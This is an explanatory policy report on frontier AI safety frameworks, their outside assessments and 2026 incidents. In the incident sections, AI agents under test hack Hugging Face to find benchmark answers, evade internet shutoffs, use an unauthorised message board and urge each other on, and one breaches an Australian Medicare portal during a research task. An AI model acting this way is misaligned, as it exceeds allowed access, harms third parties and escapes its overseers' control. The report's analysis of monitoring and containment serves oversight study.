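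| GPT-5.3-Codex: apply misalignment safeguards at High | OpenAI | The Midas Project challenged the decision | Disputed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro: apply safeguards if the cyber level is reached | Google | AISI had early access to Gemini 3 Pro | Impossible to tell |
| Mythos Preview: meet any cyber duties in the compliance framework | Anthropic | AISI tested the model's abilities | Impossible to tell |

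The Gemini entry is due more to the wording of Google's threshold than to any sign of misconduct, and Google may well have been right that its models were below that threshold. For Mythos Preview, it is hard to find a duty precise enough to check Anthropic's conduct against. Anthropic's restraint deserves credit whether or not a rule required it.

OpenAI's failure to update its framework before Astra fits none of these groups. The company wrote that it "expected" to make the update, so it broke no firm promise. But the update could have set the standard for Critical safeguards that outsiders would need to judge the two Astra decisions that now depend on OpenAI's own interpretation.

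## How closely do developers follow their frameworks, according to outside assessments?

Outside assessors can show which companies have published frameworks and how detailed those frameworks are, but they have far less evidence about whether companies follow them. Many published grades combine publication, detail and compliance into one figure. None of the main assessments separately scores how companies handle the risk that a model will help cyberattackers.

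### Who has published a framework?

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares the frameworks without scoring them. The December 2025 edition covers the same twelve companies that the Frontier Model Forum had counted. Twenty organisations had signed the Seoul commitments by then, so eight signatories had not published the frameworks they had promised.

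METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had instead published a summary of its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices.

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest of the Seoul promises to check, because an outsider just has to look for the document. Only 60 percent of signatories had published one by the end of 2025, well after the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had none in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

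### How good are the frameworks?

The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

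The team deliberately set a high standard, so a score of 34 percent doesn't mean what it would in an exam. But the team also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. The result was 54 percent, three times the median. Most companies could therefore raise their scores a great deal by adopting commitments that others have already made, although nobody has shown that those companies keep them.

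The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them. A framework combining the best existing provisions would score 75 percent, while the median score is 20 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, a standard practice in banking. Risk analysis seems to be a harder problem, since even the best provisions combined would score only 39 percent. No company states what probability of severe harm it would consider unacceptable, and none sets a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

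The Future of Life Institute grades companies as a whole across six domains, one of which is their frameworks. The others include the harm a company's products already cause and how openly the company shares information. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then assign the grades, though not every expert grades every domain. For frameworks, the institute uses SaferAI's list of topics and some of its evidence, but the institute's own panel assigns the grades.

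| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
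| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

NVIDIA (16 percent), Magic (11), Naver (10) and Cohere (8) complete SaferAI's list.

Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- for their frameworks, although neither company has one. The reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams, which may be fair as a judgement of the companies. But a reader who saw only the grades would think Z.ai had a framework slightly worse than xAI's.

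The two assessments also differ on Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because it makes firmer commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The institute's reviewers preferred Google DeepMind's framework and praised how it links capabilities to RAND's security levels.

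Some scores are for documents that companies have since replaced. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, while the institute's panel judged version 3.0. The institute reports that SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so the percentages in SaferAI's paper are no longer its latest.

Small changes in a grade are weak evidence that a company has changed. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026, but its score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute still gives the grade as C+ in its text. The institute had also added two indicators and one reviewer since the previous edition.

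### One score, step by step

Stelling and colleagues give each criterion one of seven scores between 0 and 100 percent, according to how fully the framework covers it. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Their criterion on risk tolerance is whether a company has set out, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. For cyber, they suggest stating this limit as an amount of economic damage.

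Meta scored 75 percent on this criterion because it describes catastrophic outcomes for each area, including its Cyber 3 outcome on fraud. xAI scored 50 percent. It gives figures of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or "cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure", but sets no limit for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

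OpenAI also earned 50 percent. The table shows how that mark feeds into its overall score.

| What the team scored | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether OpenAI states its tolerance in words, with some probabilities, and fully in numbers | (50 + 10 + 0) ÷ 3 | 20% |
| The above, plus how OpenAI chose its tolerance | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 | 16% |
| All of risk analysis, including thresholds | 0.35 × 16 + 0.65 × 34 | 28% |
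| Overall score, averaging identification, analysis, treatment and governance | (32 + 28 + 38 + 35) ÷ 4 | 33% |

OpenAI's 10 percent in the first row is for the figures in its definition of severe harm. The mark is low because OpenAI doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. If it did so for every risk, all three marks in the first row could rise to 100 percent, adding 5.6 points to its overall score.

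Some important promises carry little weight in the total score. A commitment to stop development when safeguards fall short, for example, makes up 3.25 percent of it. Anthropic earned half marks for this under version 2.2. If version 3.0 earned no marks for it and every other mark stayed the same, Anthropic would lose only 1.6 points, though that would be enough to put OpenAI in first place.

The institute's panel didn't penalise Anthropic heavily either. One reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel gave Anthropic the best framework grade of the nine companies. Anyone who thinks the promise to stop is the most important part of a framework will find both results too generous.

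### What the assessments reveal about cyber

SaferAI's criteria apply to all risks together, so a company with a precise cyber threshold and vague ones for other risks would get only partial credit. The useful findings on cyber are in SaferAI's explanations of its scores.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in September 2025, replaced two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with a single definition that has no number. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's marks for this change and found no clear justification for it. Google used this looser wording when it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was still below the threshold.

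Meta did better because it publishes, for each outcome, a scenario and the abilities a model would need to bring the outcome about. For Cyber 1, the automated takeover of a well-defended company network, the scenario includes holding the company to ransom for significantly less than similar services cost on the black market. This gives an assessor a benchmark, since investigators can find out what criminals charge. Meta's example of an enabling ability is solving complex capture-the-flag exercises as reliably as a professional.

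Ten of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for tracking changes in outside factors that affect the threat, such as what attackers can do or how much it costs to bring out a model's abilities. Criminals can quickly adopt new cyber tools, so a threshold that a company never compares with current attacks could soon be out of date.

The Future of Life Institute lists cyber attacks as one of several examples in its indicator on dangerous capability tests. It found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models the institute assessed. It also says it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

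The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's release of Astra. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores don't certify how safely individual models behave in use.

### Do companies do what they promise?

Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value and did not assess whether the company followed it, so a company could score well by making detailed promises and ignoring them. They also checked whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process would work. For example, a clear capability threshold could earn good marks even if it was far too high to identify a dangerous model.

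They nevertheless give one example of poor conduct involving cyber capabilities. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. It released Grok 4 in July without a model card (a published summary of a model's abilities and tests), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. In August, it published the final framework without the thresholds. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

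Since the February document was a draft, xAI could argue that it never promised to follow those thresholds. Its failure to publish the test results is harder to defend. Outsiders could compare Grok 4 with the draft because it set specific thresholds, and the final version gives them less to check.

The Future of Life Institute considers companies' conduct, including safety incidents and treatment of whistleblowers. In the previous edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers had already described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices, noting a lack of independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. But these are mostly faults in what companies have written or set up, so they don't show that a company broke its own rules.

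The 2026 index has a similar limitation. Its most widely reported finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, but this doesn't show whether they kept the pledges they had at the time. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reasonably took the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative.

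*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closer to measuring what companies do. It scored 16 companies on an older set of promises, the eight commitments that AI developers made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

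However, the researchers scored only what companies had publicly disclosed. A company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret would get the same zero as one that leaves its weights unprotected. Secrecy is more understandable for security than for other commitments, because describing defences in detail could help a thief. The 17 percent score is therefore good evidence that companies disclose little about their security, but weak evidence about how secure they are. The researchers recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

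### How much weight should the scores carry?

OpenAI scored 83 percent on the White House commitments and 33 percent on the quality of its framework, and received a C from the Future of Life Institute. Each assessment measures something different, so the results don't contradict each other, but OpenAI and its critics can easily cite whichever score suits them.

The choice of weights also affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues weight their four areas equally. If governance were excluded, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33 percent to 29 percent, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. The team based its weights on its own judgment of each criterion's importance, and other experts could reasonably choose differently. The finding that all companies scored low is more reliable than the ranking, because none reached 50 percent in any of the four areas.

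Readers can at least recalculate SaferAI's scores, because the team published its weights and its reasons for all 780 marks. The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers decide which indicators matter most and keeps their individual grades confidential. The reviewers can use their expert judgement to account for things a checklist would miss, but readers can't tell whether a C reflects broad agreement or an average of very different grades.

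Some of the institute's indicators have little to do with how a company manages its models. One records whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, which let them add unpublished evidence. The four companies that didn't respond could score lower both because the panel had less evidence about them and because it could mark them down for not taking part.

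Some assessors have ties to the developers they assess or to those developers' critics. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that it later ranked third, and disclosed this in the paper. One of the institute's seven reviewers founded and leads the advocacy group Encode. Nathan Calvin, also of Encode, argued that OpenAI had not followed its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest. These ties don't show that any mark was wrong, but they are a good reason to prefer assessments with published reasoning.

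Disclosing more can also expose a company to more criticism. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside testing related to its internal use of models. It disclosed that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the institute recommended that it assess internal risks earlier. The criticism is fair, but companies that disclosed nothing on this point did not receive the same recommendation, though some may test even later.

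SaferAI usually gives companies higher scores for publishing more detail, which encourages them to write fuller frameworks. But a detailed promise is easier to break, and in California a company can now be fined for breaking one. A lawyer might therefore advise a company to keep its wording vague and accept a lower score.

### What outside evaluators get to see

To check whether companies follow their frameworks, outsiders need access to models and internal records, preferably before release. Some already test models early. AISI had early access to Gemini 3 Pro, for example, and Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI. But an outside firm can report that a model solves certain hacking tasks without knowing whether the company ran every test its framework requires or interpreted the results fairly.

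The institute's panel found almost no independent review of this second kind. One reviewer noted that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", and another that Google DeepMind had no formal audit. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also offer to pay outside testers, which the institute thinks limits the testers' independence. Payment is hard to avoid when the work takes skilled people weeks, but a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its criticism. In its 2026 survey, the institute therefore asked companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to each evaluator.

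The timing of outside tests matters especially for cyber, because OpenAI's framework requires some safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cyber capability. If outside testers finish only after employees have been using the model widely, their results can still help OpenAI decide whether to sell the model, but they come too late to inform the decision to use it widely inside the company.

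Evaluators also need to be free to publish what they find. None of the twelve companies commits in its framework to letting outside evaluators report without interference, and all twelve scored zero on this criterion. Evaluators may have more freedom in practice than these scores suggest. Irregular has published accounts of its own tests, including results that do not fit well with OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical. But OpenAI's framework does not guarantee that evaluators can publish findings the company dislikes.

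The Frontier Model Forum has published a report on third-party assessments, but its members have made few firm promises to allow them. OpenAI's framework provides for outside tests of its safeguards and security controls, but not for an audit of whether the company follows the framework as a whole. Microsoft mentions independent internal audits, though Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether these would examine the risks or only whether staff followed procedure.

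Of the Forum's members, Anthropic made the firmest commitment to outside review. In version 2.2 of its policy, it promised a review of its compliance about once a year, but limited the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had written a safeguards report for a model without asking whether the safeguards worked. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's newer policy also provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. Those reviews could examine the substance if the reviewers see enough of the evidence.

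## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about the frameworks?

The Frontier Model Forum's cyber guidance mainly concerns people who misuse a model after its release. But in 2026, AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into outside computer systems without being told to, while their developers were training or testing them. The known damage was far below what would count as severe or catastrophic under OpenAI's framework or California's SB 53. But OpenAI's framework required few safeguards at the stage when its agents were least restricted, and one victim waited 83 days to hear from the company.

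### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into one other outside service. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

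The agents were taking the ExploitGym benchmark, and they looked for the answers online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

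Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to discover its part in the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. After a service failed in early July, OpenAI closed the routes to the internet it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI accepts in its summary of the incident that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response", though its technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

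METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis, also on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June or the company's response after 19 July. Those omitted events matter most for judging whether OpenAI followed its own procedures, and the main public account of them comes from OpenAI.

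### The Medicare portal

The second major case began with a research task rather than a cyber test. In June, OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The agent also gained access to three other government systems that month, according to Guardian reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

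Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the email about 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

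| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI finds out | 19–20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public finds out | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | By 24 September |

The email came 83 days after the Medicare breach and 29 days after OpenAI recorded it. A rule requiring companies to report within 48 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by about four weeks, but only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

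On 26 August, when OpenAI published its reports on the Hugging Face attack, it had known about the Medicare breach for two weeks, but its summary doesn't mention the breach. Naming a government website that still had the flaw would have been irresponsible, but OpenAI could have told the agency privately.

*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, had described the breach in a speech at the United Nations by 24 September. OpenAI has since apologised. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that he credited this monitoring with a much faster warning in another case,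 when OpenAI told the New South Wales government within 48 hours that an agent had gained improper access. The monitoring did not stop the agent from entering a research database at the state's crime statistics office.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, some of them dating back to April. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the same committee that after the Hugging Face attack the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. That finding is reassuring for Australia but doesn't cover sites in other countries.

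### What the Australian review recommended

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review of the Medicare breach in September and on 10 November released its 18 recommendations, all of which it accepted. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny, is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Another is that it explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, similar to Australia's existing limits on what agencies may do with information from victims of cyber attacks.

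Including near misses matters because OpenAI had one in late May, when an agent got online without permission but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. A duty to report only incidents that harmed someone would not have covered it. But requiring companies to report every case of a model misbehaving in training would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, since models often take small shortcuts to get a better score. The published recommendations don't specify how serious a case must be to require a report.

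The government has not released the review's findings. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Services Australia took part in the review, although it had mishandled the email itself. Without the findings, outsiders can't tell how the reviewers divided the blame for the delay between the agency and OpenAI. In its public statement, the government criticised only OpenAI, calling its disclosure "inadequate".

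### Which rules applied?

OpenAI had anticipated something like the Hugging Face attack. Its framework sets a High cyber threshold partly because an autonomous model might escape containment. But for models rated High, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment only before large-scale internal use, and OpenAI could argue that testing a model is not "using" it. On that reading, a High model needed security controls during the July tests, but only a Critical model would have needed the further safeguards during development. OpenAI did not rate any model Critical until September. It describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't give its rating.

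OpenAI had justified going without these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing that the model lacked long-range autonomy. That argument is harder to make for later models, since agents that pursued an attack through a series of systems over several days had considerable autonomy of this kind.

The Medicare agent's internal research task might count as large-scale internal use, given that OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs. But the cyber provisions are poorly suited to an agent that was supposed to be collecting statistics. Tightening only the rules for a developer's hacking tests would not have prevented this breach.

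Anthropic's main policy had no cyber threshold. The closest provision was its threshold for sabotage by AI systems in positions of trust, which does not clearly cover a model taking a test. Anthropic's separate compliance framework may have been more relevant.

None of these texts clearly obliged a developer to tell a third party that an agent had broken into that party's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they had discretion over whether to notify, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

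### When the test is the hazard

Developers run these tests because their frameworks require them, but the conditions that bring out a model's full ability also contributed to the July attack. OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that protect its public products, and the agents that drove the attack were applying exceptionally high reasoning effort to tasks that may have had no solution.

Developers can make realistic tests safer by monitoring them. Filters block the skills that testers want to measure, but monitoring can run without changing the result. OpenAI already had systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

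That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI made it after studying the attack and knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who investigated the 27 June alert let the run continue. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which may be the more important change.

The instructions given to the agents also mattered. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, its model was more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding systems when it ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. This is one company's result on one kind of task, but it suggests that part of the danger came from testing models under conditions quite unlike those in OpenAI's products.

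### The Forum's arrangements for incidents

The Frontier Model Forum had been preparing for incidents since its information-sharing agreement of 28 March 2025. Meserole, its executive director, told Congress that all six members are party to the voluntary agreement. It gives them a private channel for sharing vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models and agents. The Forum published a progress update on the channel on 16 February 2026 and a brief on information sharing, incident reporting and incident response on 12 May. It published another brief, on security practices for agents, on 3 June, about five weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

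There is no public evidence that OpenAI used the channel for the 2026 incidents. Its August summary names several organisations that the company informed or worked with, including Hugging Face, METR, Redwood Research, the security company CrowdStrike and the maker of the software that the agents had exploited. The Frontier Model Forum isn't among them. The latest entry in the Forum's list of publications, from 31 July, is about biological tools, and no title on the list refers to the attack. This is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't use the channel, since a private channel is supposed to leave few public traces.

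The channel could have been most useful in late May. Anthropic searched its records after the attack on Hugging Face, but it might have begun nearly two months earlier if OpenAI had told the other members what its staff saw in May. OpenAI could not have shared that warning then, because its incident response leaders, who were responsible for sharing it, had not grasped the significance of the message board even in early July.

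The channel would not have helped the victims directly either, because neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government agency is a member of the Forum. In June, Meserole advised American policymakers to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones, arguing that building on working relationships would be faster. That is sensible for exchanges among developers and with the US government, but the Medicare breach showed its limits. OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox in Australia, where it apparently either had no better channel or did not use one.

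He also asked for clearer rules on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and on when governments might have to publish what companies tell them in confidence. The Australian recommendation on protecting disclosures addresses a similar concern.

The brief on agents was more relevant to preventing the attacks. As Meserole summarises it, agent security has four layers: the model, the software harness around it, the environment it runs in, and the outside tools it can use. Failures in the first two are hard to predict, so developers should rely on strict controls in the other two to limit the damage. He recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires. For riskier uses, an agent should not be able to read private data, receive untrusted content and communicate externally all at once.

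OpenAI had tried to follow a similar principle by switching off internet access for many of its runs, but the controls failed because the agents found flaws in them. The usual advice about untrusted content also assumes that the danger comes from outsiders who plant instructions for the agent to read. In July, some agents set aside their reservations about an attack because another agent had sent them a message approving it. Developers therefore need to treat messages from their own agents as untrusted too, and OpenAI says it is now training its models to do so.

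### Did the frameworks miss the main risk?

One could conclude that the frameworks focused on the wrong risk. They addressed the danger of criminals and spies getting help from a finished product, but some of the most striking attacks of 2026 came from unfinished models inside the companies. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" about loss of control.

This goes too far if it means that misuse was the lesser danger. Criminals had already used AI for extortion, and a state-sponsored group had used it for spying. In Australia, by contrast, Albanese described the direct implications of the breach as "minor". The developers' agents were looking for test answers and health statistics, and no one has reported much lasting damage from them. They could have done much more damage if their task had led them into a hospital's network, but that remains hypothetical.

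The other view is that the frameworks were never meant to cover security inside the laboratory. This is a fair defence of the Forum, whose cyber report explicitly excludes measures that protect models from compromise and whose brief on agents had begun to fill the gap before July. The argument works poorly for OpenAI, because its framework had identified the danger but did not clearly require the company to contain and monitor a model rated High from the first test in which it could use tools.

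Other developers have no finished solution to copy. After OpenAI published its technical report, IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) said it was still unclear which standards, controls and governance structures the industry should adopt.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This requirement would almost certainly have covered the July research model. It is unclear whether it would have covered the Medicare agent, because OpenAI's email to Services Australia identified the agent only as "an OpenAI model".

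## Who can make developers keep to these standards?

Since January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own framework may also be breaking the law in California. A New York law takes effect in January 2027, the European Union has its own rules, and Australia plans to introduce some. Under most of these laws, developers decide what to promise and are penalised only if they break the promise. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a private standards body, and several companies have signed pledges that carry no legal penalties.

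### California's SB 53

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a framework and comply with it. The law sets no cyber threshold, so each developer sets its own.

When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

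SB 53's duty to comply may not cover every cyber threshold a developer sets. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and catastrophic risk doesn't seem to include cyberattacks that people direct. A developer could therefore argue that a threshold about helping human attackers is voluntary. OpenAI could add that its cyber thresholds are in the Preparedness Framework, which it did not write for SB 53. The state could reply that OpenAI calls that document the foundation of its approach. No court appears to have ruled on either point.

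A developer can also change its framework. Under AGORA's copy of the text, the developer has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. On a plain reading, it could relax a threshold, release a model a week later and publish the change two weeks after that.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most kinds of incident count only if they cause injury, death or catastrophic harm, and the attack on Hugging Face caused none of these. It might still have qualified under a provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in May would have been even harder to fit into the definition. Reports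 go to the state, so the law would not have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face or the Australian government.

Lawmakers added some of these limits while the bill was moving through the legislature. An earlier version had a maximum penalty of $10 million and protected contractors who reported wrongdoing. A second analysis by the California Legislature lists both among the provisions that lawmakers cut back, along with categories of incident that now count only if they cause harm.

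### A lawsuit under older laws

California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance", and no public penalty followed.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two much older laws over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite signs that its agents had escaped.

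IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted misled customers instead. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to its practices, which could affect the company far more than a $400,000 penalty.

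OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Four advocacy groups, including the consumer group Public Citizen, had filed a broader suit on 12 November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. The groups want a court order rather than damages. Private plaintiffs generally must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which may be difficult for groups that no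 agent attacked.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and uses the same revenue threshold. Developers must publish safety plans but, as under SB 53, they set their own cyber thresholds. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the state amended the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

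The main addition in New York's RAISE Act is a dedicated regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. Developers will fund the office through fees. In principle, it could use its rule-making power to ask for more detail about cyber tests than companies now choose to publish.

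New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* explains that the duty applies whenever a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait until it is certain. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final text omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

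Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. That could fill the largest gap in the other two state laws, since an auditor can look at records that a company would not publish. But cyber capabilities can advance a lot between annual audits. Less than seven months passed between OpenAI's first High model and the announcement of its first Critical one.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to meet these duties. The code's safety and security chapter lists cyber offence as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. The others are loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear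 weapons.

The code also covers models that make attacks easier for people, which SB 53's definition does not. A signatory sets its own risk tiers, but it must justify them and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally before release, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. If its model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it must submit an initial report within five days.

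Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the act and show in some other way that it does.

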